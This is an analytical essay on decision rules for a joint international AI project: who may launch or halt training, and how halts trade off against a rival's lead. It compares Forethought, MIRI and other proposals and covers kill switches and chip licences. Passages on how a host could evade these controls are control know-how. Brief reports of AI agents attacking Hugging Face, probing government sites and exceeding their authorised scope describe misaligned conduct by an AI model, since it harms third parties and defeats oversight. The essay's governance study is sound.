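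Nine hesitant members would also halt a bad project only about a quarter of the time if none had a private reason, whereas a launch rule requiring six votes would stop 99.7 per cent of bad projects if everyone voted according to their tests. Governments may be bolder than pilots, and 4 per cent is only an illustration. Still, a government can't avoid the question in a vote by staying silent, because an abstention counts against the launch.

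Public debates and penalties for abuse, such as fees, can deter member states with honest doubts as well as those that halt a project for gain. A short halt that the others can override avoids deterring honest members, because they have less to regret if their worries prove unfounded.

Even a short halt happens only if someone calls it, so the pilots' reluctance is another reason to require renewal votes at the few points where danger rises sharply. Each state should have to attach its own test results to its vote. It would then have to explain a vote to continue despite a bad result or an objection despite a good one.

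## Pausing when rivals continue

The strongest objection to letting any one member call a halt is that the halt doesn't bind rivals. A state that votes against renewing a training run stops work only in the shared laboratory. If the coalition is ahead of a less careful rival, each month of pause shortens its lead, and a long enough pause lets the rival launch first, which could cause the disaster the cautious state was trying to prevent.

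The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants states to stop work on superintelligence until they can build it safely. But it thinks that if the leading country paused alone, the second-place country would catch up and carry on as before. If only the careful countries paused, the reckless ones would pull ahead.

### The curse among projects

The unilateralist's curse can return between separate projects, because the coalition's voting rule doesn't bind outsiders. Suppose four outside projects could each release a model like the coalition's, which is worth −1, and each acts on its own estimate of the model's value. On the earlier assumptions, there is a 49.9 per cent chance that at least one of the four wrongly releases its model. If the coalition's nine members decide by majority, the chance of a wrongful release by anyone, inside or outside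 the coalition, rises to 50.3 per cent. Giving every member a veto lowers it only to 49.9 per cent.

The coalition would gain far more by recruiting rivals. If two of the four projects joined it and accepted its majority votes, the risk would fall to about 29 per cent. They might refuse to join without a veto, as the great powers did when they founded the UN. The veto would then reduce the risk mainly by bringing rivals in, and hardly at all by stopping the coalition's own mistakes.

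These figures are for rivals that mean well, and one that wanted power for itself would launch more often.

### How much lead a pause uses up

In the earlier example, a good launch gains 1, a bad launch loses 200 and a month's pause loses 0.01. If only one of the nine members objects, pausing is better than launching at once by 0.0022.

Suppose the pause also raises the chance that a rival launches an unsafe system first, with the same loss of 200. With one objector, pausing is no longer worthwhile if it raises that chance by more than 0.0022 ÷ 200, or about 1 in 90,000. With two objectors the limit is about 1 in 1,100, and with three it is about 1.5 per cent.

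Only the danger that the pause adds should count against pausing. If the rival would launch the same unsafe system next month whatever the coalition did, the pause adds no danger. The objection works only if the coalition's launch would prevent the rival's or limit the damage, for instance by finding the security flaws that the rival's system would exploit. Launching a better office assistant would do neither. It might even speed up the rival, since Anthropic's chief executive accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

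No intelligence service can measure a chance of 1 in 90,000, so members would have to work from an estimate of the lead. The table assumes that half the rival's launches would be unsafe, and that the rival's true time to catch up follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about a two-thirds chance of falling between 0.6 and 1.65 times the estimate.

| Estimated lead | Added chance that the rival launches an unsafe system first | Objectors needed to justify a month's pause |
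|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 in 6 million | 1 |
| 6 months | 1 in 12,000 | 2 |
| 3 months | 0.7% | 3 |
| 2 months | 4% | 4 |
| 1 month | 25% | 5 |

The result in the first row doesn't hold if there is even one chance in 1,000 that the rival has a secret project about to finish. The added chance is then at least 1 in 2,000, and a lone objector can't justify a pause, however large the lead is.

In this calculation, the danger depends on the ratio of the lead to the length of the halt. A two-month halt with a six-month lead is as risky as a one-month halt with a three-month lead. Limiting each halt to 30 days doesn't protect the coalition if several members can call halts in turn, because the rival benefits from their combined length.

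The number of states needed to call a halt should rise as the project's lead over its rivals shrinks. One state might be enough while the lead is a year or more, but two might be needed at six months and three at three months. Each halt would then make the next one harder to call, because it would use up some of the lead.

Whoever estimates the lead would then control the halt right. A host that wants to launch has a reason to say the rival is close behind, and a state that wants to stop has a reason to say the opposite. The founders could ask a separate panel to publish an estimate every few months, so that the estimate is settled before a dispute begins.

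### Racing towards a shared disaster

Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that rivals in a race will not necessarily become more careful as the possible disaster gets worse, even if a launch could ruin everyone.

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I and, if the system turns out to be safe, wins a prize worth V, of which the other state gets a share S. The chance that it is safe is π. If it is unsafe, each state loses D, whichever of them deployed it. The payoffs are

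leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. Each state prefers to lead once V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. A state with no rival, weighing only its own gains and losses, would wait until V exceeded (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). Tan calls the range of V between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a state in it deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so.

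Suppose I is 10, D is 100, π is 80 per cent and the loser gets nothing. The racing states deploy once the prize is worth 12.5. A state with no rival would wait until it was worth 37.5, and a planner who counted both states' losses would wait until 62.5. If the disaster were ten times as bad, the lone state would wait until 262.5 and the planner until 512.5, but the racing states would still deploy at 12.5.

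The pressure to deploy increases if a state trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. In the same example, a state that puts its own chance of a safe launch at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70 per cent would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing, to stop the rival from going first. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. The premium grows with D, so the state that most fears disaster may also race the hardest.

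Tan describes this as the unilateralist's curse, but the 2016 definition excludes it. Bostrom and colleagues assumed actors who want the common good, whereas Tan's states want the prize for themselves and, in the basic model, agree on every number. The saviour premium is closer to the curse because it rests on a wish to prevent a disaster and a judgement that may be too flattering, though the state still hopes to win as well. Pooling estimates, a remedy for the curse, would not help two states that already agree.

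The result depends heavily on what happens if a state waits. Tan compares deploying now with letting the rival deploy now, at the same level of safety. The model omits the case where both wait, even though Tan assumes that safety improves with research time. If π rose as Tan's formula describes, from 70 per cent after one year to 91 per cent after two, both states would gain from waiting together. Tan omits this case because, Tan argues, each side should expect the other to keep accelerating once a race is under way. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in a 2025 RAND study that Tan discusses, instead looked at states choosing before the race begins. They found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of going first.

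A coalition with a long lead isn't in the position Tan describes, because its rival can't deploy now. Tan accepts that if reliable monitoring shows the rival is far behind, the leader can weigh the danger in the ordinary way again. But monitoring can also lead a state that sees its rival about to finish to rush out an unsafe system of its own.

Tan doubts that voluntary pauses will work because they don't change the payoffs, whereas sharing the prize would. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed 40 per cent of the prize, neither state would deploy earlier than the planner would. A coalition removes the race between its members by sharing the benefits among them, but to slow an outside rival, it would have to offer that rival a share too.

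The other remedy is a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys a system without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the damage from the disaster. Tan admits nobody could pay that, though a smaller deposit would still discourage some launches.

### What the companies did in 2026

In February 2026, according to Semafor, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. As in the table, the decision to halt depends on the lead, but Anthropic itself judges both the lead and the danger.

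That summer the companies talked mostly about slowing down together. In June, Anthropic said that slowing AI development worldwide "would likely be a good thing" if it were possible, as Gizmodo reported. In July, people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition saying that no laboratory could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

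Less than three weeks later, OpenAI announced that it had done so. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, and its next model, Astra, seemed likely to be dangerously good at hacking. OpenAI said that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

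OpenAI also made pausing the default response to the highest-priority alerts from its monitoring system. Staff have 30 minutes to establish that such an alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The people who want to continue therefore have to make their case first, as they would at a checkpoint where approval must be renewed. The monitoring reduces the company's lead, since it adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed for the work it covers.

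In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models, its second pause in three months (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). Reuters reported that the company also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

OpenAI's main competitor, Anthropic, didn't stop in response. When OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. By 2 September Anthropic had revealed that it had paused some of its own advanced training, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, links that pause to worries about attacks by AI agents rather than to OpenAI's example. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus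 5.5, in the month of OpenAI's second pause.

In September Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier". He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also wanted democratic governments and industry to govern the speed of development together, and the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. The US government declined to slow the industry. On 29 September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported, though the same day he signed a voluntary accord with six companies on internal controls and outside auditors.

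Amodei went further on 30 November. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If nine states were considering a six-week pause before a launch, they would need two objectors to trigger it with a 12-month lead, three with a six-month lead and four with a three-month lead. Anthropic delayed the start of a run rather than a launch, and its smaller research projects continued (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026), so it probably lost less than six weeks.

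Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to competitive pressure and investors' demands.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check these pauses. Only the company knew the original start date, and it alone will decide when its security is good enough. Its share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in October and warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

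Companies do pause alone, contrary to the July petition and to a strict reading of Tan's model. But these pauses lasted weeks rather than months and left much other work running. OpenAI's also followed incidents whose consequences fell partly on the company. Tan's model allows for this, since a loss that only the leader bears doesn't cancel out. The pauses are weaker evidence of how a company would behave if the danger were the same for everybody and its own share of the blame were small.

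### Pausing on condition that others do

A state could call a halt that continues only if the rival also stops. With a six-month lead, one objector would be enough to justify a month's pause if the chance of the rival matching it were at least 87 per cent. With a three-month lead, the chance would have to be at least 99.8 per cent.

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's first pledge to slow down applied only if every rival did the same, which the blog called a promise that Anthropic would never have to keep. That condition gives each rival a veto over the pause. The condition would be easier to meet if it covered only the projects close enough to overtake the leader.

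Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties. Someone who would still refuse is relying on the other two reasons, which a verified agreement with China wouldn't address.

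Verifying a pause is the harder part. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Muhammad Amir doubts that Washington would accept a freeze without confirming that Beijing was observing it, or that Beijing would pause while American firms were ahead. Inspectors can examine the centrifuges in a nuclear plant, he argues, but AI depends on data, algorithms, talent and chips spread across the world economy. Within a year of the United States restricting China's access to advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips.

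The MIRI Technical Governance Team thinks controlling chips could still keep a halt in place. American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. Chips also wear out, so a country cut off from new ones would gradually lose computing capacity. But the group's plan needs both the United States and China to take part. If China joined, the agreement would cover advances by the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, and outsiders would find it almost impossible to catch up.

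Forethought's nine founding members don't include China, so Amir's objection stands for that coalition. They include the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, which is a main supplier of the specialised memory the chips need, but they don't include Taiwan. The coalition could slow a rival by refusing to sell to it. That would lengthen the coalition's lead and make halts safer, but the coalition couldn't verify that the rival had stopped.

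Shared measurements might help before any treaty does. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* to limit how capable AI becomes relative to people, with proof of safeguards at each step. Progress would be judged partly by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI has decided to publish its own scores over time. If rivals published comparable scores, a coalition could estimate its lead much better. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed similar standards (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that ignored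 it.

### Sabotage as a veto from outside

Another reply is that states able to sabotage an AI project already hold a veto over it. A state with capable hackers or missiles could damage a rival's data centres before a dangerous system was ready. If so, the coalition could halt its own project without losing the lead, because it could stop the rival too.

In principle, sabotage works like a one-way veto, but it lacks the safeguards that make a halt right tolerable inside a coalition. The saboteur doesn't have to give reasons, nobody can override it, and the damage may last for years. Sabotage is also subject to the reverse curse. If three outside states could each stop a project worth +1 by sabotage, and each acted on its own estimate, at least one would wrongly stop it about 40 per cent of the time. States that saw the project as a threat to their own power would do so more often.

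Sabotage is also an unreliable veto. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites Iran, whose nuclear programme has been sabotaged repeatedly, as an example of what a state breaking an AI agreement could expect. The repeated attacks suggest that each one only delayed the programme. The group also warns that if states aren't sure they can stop a forbidden project, they may abandon the agreement and join the race. To make a lone objector's pause safe at a six-month lead, sabotage would have to stop the rival about 87 per cent of the time, the same figure as for a matching pause.

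The threat of sabotage could also make a rival harder to monitor. A state that expects it will bury or disperse its data centres, and the coalition will then know less about its own lead. That makes every halt riskier, even one called in good faith.

### Acting against a rival

The second half of the proposed rule would require broad agreement before the coalition uses its model against a rival. This partly conflicts with the first half, because a coalition that wants to pause often needs a long lead, and attacking the rival's project is one way to get it.

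The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of how many of the nine members should have to agree before attacking a rival's project. Suppose that attacking a harmless project would lose 1,000 through retaliation or war, while failing to stop a truly dangerous one would lose 200, a loss ratio of 5. Assume also, in favor of attacking, that an attack always works and that stopping a dangerous project provokes no retaliation. If the project is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless before the members examine the evidence, six should have to agree. If only one alarm in a hundred is real, seven should. Unanimity would be right only if the loss ratio multiplied by the odds that the project is harmless exceeded 16,384, so the case for making an attack hard to approve is much stronger than the case for letting any one member forbid it.

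But those votes would rarely be independent. Evidence about a secret foreign project may come from one member's spies, in which case all nine states would be judging the same report. If such reports are right 80 per cent of the time, even nine votes can't raise the odds above 4 to 1, which is too low to justify an attack at a loss ratio of 5. An attack should therefore require a second, independent source as well as enough votes.

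Broad agreement doesn't protect the rival either. All nine members might gain from crippling a competitor, and a unanimous vote would then show only that they shared an interest. Launches inside the coalition have this problem too, but it is more serious for an attack because the main loser has no vote.

The coalition has milder options. Restricting chip exports slows a rival without breaking into its systems, and the members can lift the restrictions later. A simple majority might be enough to adopt them, but each supplier would have to enforce its own part. The Netherlands, for example, could undo a ban on chip-making machines by letting ASML sell them. Members could also tell the rival what they fear and ask for an explanation. Amir favours direct lines between major powers for when an automated system raises an alarm, because each side benefits from not misreading the other, even if they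 don't trust each other. The United States and China agreed on an incident hotline in September. Amir would also require a human to authorise any use of lethal force, and a coalition could extend that rule to any attack its model carries out.

A member might call a halt and then argue that the coalition's shrinking lead means it must attack the rival. The coalition should reject that argument, because its members can stop the lead from shrinking by ending the halt. The case for an attack should rest on evidence that the rival's system is dangerous and close to launch.

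## Rules proposed for joint AI projects

Most proposed rules for a shared AI project, or for a treaty to control AI, specify more carefully who may start the work than who may stop it. Forethought's plan for nine founding states is the most detailed, but it covers stopping in only one phrase about switches.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) had already proposed a single permitted project in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. One institution would have the sole right to develop advanced AI, with a moratorium everywhere else. If the moratorium held, the unilateralist's curse could not arise between separate projects, and safety would depend on how the institution's members made decisions.

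Later drafts differ on who should do the work. Forethought wants the founding states to hire companies. MIRI wants nobody to do it yet, and its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would ban large training runs. MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has the same aim but different voting rules. Hastings-Woodhouse designed a board for a project run by the US government alone. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025), who co-wrote the papers on the curse, would leave the work to one or more companies with shareholders around the world. In *Who's Driving?*, Young (2025) imagined a consortium whose members share their models with each other.

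### Who would have to agree to a launch

Forethought's proposal gives the United States 52% of the project's shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% is for countries that follow the project's rules, whether or not they join it, and other states and companies can buy the remaining 23% in stages. Votes are proportional to shares. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, require two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

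The United States can block any deployment, because everyone else together holds only 48 shares. Any four founders can also block a deployment, because only five would be left in favour. For example, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Australia and Canada could together prevent the deployment of a finished model even if every other member wanted it.

No founder except the United States has the right to block a deployment alone, but the vote is close enough that another founder sometimes could. The nine founders hold 67 of the 100 shares, just above the two-thirds (66.7) required. If one of the smaller founders refuses, the rest will almost certainly need votes from states that joined later. Suppose the eight smaller founders split their 15 shares equally. The United States and five of them would have 61.4 votes and would need 5.3 more from elsewhere. They would also need those votes to override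 another member's halt, if that counted as a major decision.

This assumes that every share carries a vote. But companies can't vote under Forethought's plan, and countries that follow the rules without joining may not be able to either, since Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. If only member states' shares carry votes, the American position is stronger.

| Whose shares count | US share of the votes | What the US needs from others to reach two-thirds |
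|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52.0% | 14.7% of the votes |
| The founders' 67, and 23 bought by other states | 57.8% | 8.9% of the votes |
| The founders' 67 only | 77.6% | Nothing |

On the last count, the United States would meet the voting requirement alone. It would need an ally only if other states bought more than 11 of the 23 shares. Until then, only the requirement for six founders would prevent it from deploying a model on its own.

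Forethought's draft treaty, an appendix to the plan, drops that requirement. Major decisions need only two-thirds of the votes. If all 100 shares counted, and China joined and bought 15 of them, the United States and China could deploy a model over the objections of all eight other founders. The omission may be a mistake, since the appendix is supposed to spell out the same plan, but the treaty is the part that governments would sign.

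If the members are equally good judges, the American veto makes decisions worse even with the founders' test. Suppose again that each founder is right 80 per cent of the time, and that later members supply enough votes whenever the United States and five other founders agree. About 75 per cent of good launches and 0.2 per cent of bad ones then pass. The seven-vote rule passes almost as many good launches but only about a seventh as many bad ones.

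Training runs are a bigger gap, because Forethought's list of major decisions includes the choice of company to build the models but not the start of a run. The United States could therefore start one by itself. The founders could use the project's "responsible scaling policy", which needs two-thirds of the votes, to set conditions for each new run.

The draft treaties start from the opposite default. *An International Agreement* bans training a model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a thousandth of the 10^27 threshold Forethought proposes for controlling runs outside its project. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either side's inspectors can refuse. The drafters' notes on this article describe it as reporting without approval, so they may not have settled the point. Under MIRI's other draft, which is looser,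 a run may go ahead if the agency in charge doesn't answer within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes by giving notice. Exceptions to the ban on larger runs need the votes of ten of the fifteen states on a council.

Hastings-Woodhouse's board would have to approve each stage of a model's development by a supermajority. It would vote before the first stage of training, after that stage, before the laboratory used the model internally, and whenever someone wanted to give the model access to new systems or data. She suggests appointing the board the way the United States appoints its Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, no more than three of them from one party. If the AI board also had five members and a supermajority meant four, two experts could block a launch, and three members of the president's party could not approve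 one alone.

In Bostrom's model, the company decides what to build and sell, subject to the law of the country where it is based. Other governments can buy shares, sue in American courts if the company neglects a legal duty to the public, and keep its products out of their own markets. Bostrom notes that if several companies compete, one might hold back a harmful product and another might sell it anyway, which he treats as a reason to prefer one company, or very few.

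Young's consortium would nearly recreate the curse among its members. Its core members would have at least about a fifth of the leading laboratories' computing power and would get immediate access to each other's weights. They would vote on major decisions, but any of them could deploy the shared model without waiting for the vote. Young proposes to punish members that break the rules by cutting off their access to the shared models within 72 hours of verifying the breach, but they would keep the copies they already had.

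### Who could stop work already under way

In Forethought's project, only the United States could stop a training run by vote. Stopping a run isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States could do it with its 52 votes, while everyone else combined has only 48.

Every founder's leaders would have access to the kill switches. Forethought doesn't specify whether one leader could trigger a shutdown alone, whether it would stop every data centre or only one, or who could turn the machines back on. If one switch stops everything, each founder has a one-way veto with no time limit and no override. If several leaders have to act together, a state that is the only one to notice a danger must first persuade the others. The draft treaty mentions neither the switches nor the division of the weights, so the founders would have to negotiate both from scratch.

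Forethought's one stated reason for the switches is to guard against defection by the United States, such as an American government taking full control of the data centres once they have produced AGI. A switch for that purpose should be hard for the host to reverse. If members can also halt the project to guard against honest error, the group should be able to reverse the halt easily, because the state that called it may be mistaken. The founders would probably need both an ordinary pause that six members could end and an emergency cut-off for use if the host seized the machines.

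*An International Agreement* proposes a treaty whose technical body can pause a permitted run if monitors see worrying behaviour. But the United States and China, the first members of the treaty's Executive Council, can each veto the body's decisions to approve runs and, apparently, its decisions to pause them. If so, China could cancel a pause on its own run. The United States could then refuse to approve China's next run, but it could not stop the current one.

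The nearest thing to a short halt is the authority of the technical body's head to tighten the limits at once in an emergency. The change lasts 30 days, after which either power can end it by withholding approval. In MIRI's other draft, the agency can also order a pause, and no state has a veto. The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats on the agency's fifteen-member council, but each has one vote, like the other members. A state that wanted to stop a run would have to persuade the agency or seven other council members. MIRI may have offered vetoes in *An International Agreement* for the same reason the UN has them. MIRI expects powerful states to join only if the terms suit their security and economic interests.

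Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal comes closest to making a project easy to stop and hard to start. The president or any member of the technical staff could halt a run, but the board would have the final say on resuming it. As precedents, she cites Toyota's production lines, where a worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and the many construction firms that let any employee stop dangerous work.

Giving so many people the right to stop a run makes mistaken halts likely. If 500 staff each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of misusing that right in a given month, the chance of at least one mistaken halt that month would be 39 per cent. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts this because senior staff would have to approve any pause longer than about an hour. She also worries about sabotage, and offers a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause and a risk team would have to answer quickly.

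Letting engineers stop a run, subject to an official's review, might not work in a joint project of nine states. In a national project, the engineer and the reviewing official work for the same government. In a joint project, a government could tell its own engineers to stop a run every few hours. Someone outside the engineer's national chain of command would have to review each halt, and the rules would have to count repeated halts by the same country's staff as one.

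Here is how the plans compare.

| Plan | Who must agree to a launch | Who could stop work under way |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought, main text | The US, five other founders and two-thirds of the votes | The US by vote; any founder by switch, if one switch is enough |
| Forethought, draft treaty | Two-thirds of the votes | The US by vote |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | US and Chinese inspectors, for medium-sized runs | A technical body, unless the US or China vetoes its order |
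| MIRI, tentative draft | An agency, whose silence counts as approval after 30 days | The agency |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | A supermajority of the board | Any technical employee, briefly; the president; the board |
| Bostrom | The company, unless the host government forbids it | The company or the host government |
| Young | Core members by vote, though each holds the weights | No single member |

### Intelsat, CERN and ITER

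Forethought modelled its plan on Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global network of communications satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and the rules kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent. Fourteen kinds of important decision also needed the support of other members holding 12.5 per cent of the votes.

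Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 per cent, which left the Europeans with 31.4. If all the Europeans refused, an important decision failed, because the other three couldn't supply the required 12.5 per cent. But for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launching satellites, the requirement dropped to 8.5 per cent after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan could then carry the decision with the United States, so the Europeans could delay it for two months but not block it.

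A rule like this would let the host of an AI project wait until its partners' objections to a launch stopped counting. Such a rule made sense for satellites because a mistaken contract wasted money and the members could learn from it. With an AI model, the members should spend the 60 days on new tests and then vote again at the same threshold.

Intelsat's members took most decisions unanimously, so the voting rules may have mattered mainly as an implicit threat. The United States also agreed from the start to renegotiate. The permanent agreements, in force from 1973, limited it to 40 per cent of the votes, so it could no longer pass a decision alone. Forethought's draft treaty includes a similar promise, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. This promise may be worth less, because in the 1970s the United States still wanted other countries to use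 and pay for the network, while a government that controlled AGI might need its partners much less than before.

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international project to build a fusion reactor, are the other usual models. Forethought's overview of voting rules lists CERN among organisations that normally decide by majority, but Young describes it as having veto rights. ITER weights votes by contribution. The European Union has 45 per cent and no other member has more than about 10 per cent, so the EU would need at least one partner to win a simple-majority vote. Many ITER decisions must be unanimous, including those on the budget, new members and the choice of director-general. Forethought's overview is a rough note that relies heavily on conversations with language models, so founders should check the treaties before copying either organisation.

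ITER's budget rule comes closest of these to letting one member halt a project. If the work can't continue without an agreed budget, any member could stop it by refusing to agree to one. That would be far too slow for a training run that had gone wrong, and a member could use the power to demand better terms. None of the three organisations offers founders a tested rule for stopping dangerous work at short notice.

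### What the agreements of 2026 allow

In 2026, governments and companies made several arrangements that let outsiders examine AI development more closely. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported in June that the US government would ask developers for a month's access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. Three months later, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework behind the order, which was still confidential.

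A month's access gives officials time to find a problem, but a voluntary framework doesn't give them the power to stop a release. Ten days after the executive order, the government used a separate Commerce Department order to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

The September White House accord is voluntary too. An outside auditor may find that a company has ignored its own limits and report it, but the company still decides whether to stop. The incident hotline between the United States and China doesn't oblige either side to halt anything.

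Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, which companies could extend to include a right to halt. If a company adopted Hastings-Woodhouse's rule and gave evaluators the same authority as its technical staff, one outsider could stop a run for an hour and force senior managers to explain why it should continue. Without such a rule, an evaluator who sees something alarming can only report it.

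None of these arrangements gives a foreign government the right to stop an American laboratory, or the American government the right to stop a foreign one. The European Commission has a stronger power, since it can request a model's withdrawal, but only from the European market.

### Divided keys, expiring licences and borders

Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that governments should have an "off-switch" for AI, by which he meant the technical, institutional and legal means to restrict it if they ever decide to. He said building one would not mean shutting everything down. In a joint project, the technical means would have to work even if the host objected.

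Forethought proposes dividing the key to the encrypted weights so that any six of the nine founders could unlock them together. In a simpler version that requires two members, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each member knows one other point on the line. Two points determine a line, so any two members can work out the key. One member alone learns nothing about it, because a line through a single point can go in any direction. To require six members, the coalition uses a curve that takes six points to determine. Any four founders could keep the weights locked by withholding their points, and four is also the number who can block a deployment by vote.

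Locking the weights protects a model in storage. It does little to stop one that is already running, because the chips need the unlocked weights to run it. Stopping a running model takes a different mechanism, such as one Bostrom mentions in which a set number of key-holders could disable critical hardware remotely. But a host can block the command by cutting the data centre's connection.

Each chip could be made to work only while it held an unexpired licence carrying the members' digital signatures. If a licence needed all nine members' signatures, any member could halt the project by declining to sign the next one, and the host would have no halt command to intercept. The small processors that Aarne and Petrie studied could check the licences.

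The founders would then have to choose how long a licence lasts. With daily licences, a halt takes effect within a day. But if each member's signing system fails one day in a thousand, the project stops by accident about three times a year. Weekly licences that members could renew at any point during the week would make accidental halts very rare, but a run could continue for up to a week after a member decided to stop it.

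Licences could also include the override that limits a mistaken halt. The chips would accept a licence with nine signatures at any time, or one with six signatures once 30 days had passed since the last licence ran out. One state could then stop the work for a month, and six could restart it afterwards. The chips would need a clock that the host can't change.

A cruder form of control is for a government to cut the power to data centres on its own soil, which takes no special technology. Forethought's proposal would put half the data centres in the United States and half in the eight other founding states, an average of about 6 per cent of the total in each. One of the eight acting alone would slow a training run slightly and might force it back to its last saved copy. All eight together would halve the computing power, so a run with two months left would take four. Bostrom treats seizure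 of data centres by their host countries as a last resort if the United States breaks its side of the agreement.

### What the host could still do

A host that decided to keep the model could begin by copying it. While a model runs, its unlocked weights are in the machines' memory, and engineers with physical control of the building have a good chance of extracting them unless the chips are very well protected. The host would then run the copy on computers that no foreign key or licence controls. The United States would have many such computers, because its companies own most of the world's largest data centres.

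If copying failed, the host could train the model again. It would have the training code and many of the engineers who wrote it, and it could take over private computing capacity under laws such as the Defense Production Act. It could also tamper with the switches in advance, since American companies design most AI chips, so foreign inspectors would need to examine the chips before installation and monitor them afterwards. The person at the data centre who carries out an order to halt would be subject to American law, whatever the treaty required.

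A switch or an expired licence would still give the other founders time to respond while the host worked to get round it. Forethought lists threats they could make to persuade the United States to join, and the same threats could discourage it from defecting. They could refuse to supply chips or chipmaking machines, ban their citizens from working on American projects, and close their markets to American AI. Some could threaten cyber attacks or strikes on data centres. Forethought concedes that many of these seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently once they believe AGI is close.

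Threats to cut off chip supplies work slowly, because chips already installed keep running. They would be strongest before the host had a usable model and weakest just after, when it would be most tempted to defect. The founders might do better to require fresh consent from six members before the last stage of training, while the host still needed the others' half of the computers to finish.

Bostrom relies instead on investors and courts. If investors in many countries, including wealthy and influential Americans, own shares in the company, a government that seized it would be taking their money. They would have a reason to resist, and courts have long experience of protecting property. This might restrain a government that wanted the profits, but it would do less to restrain one that expected the model to give it power over the courts and investors. Bostrom proposes the arrangement only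 for the period before full superintelligence.
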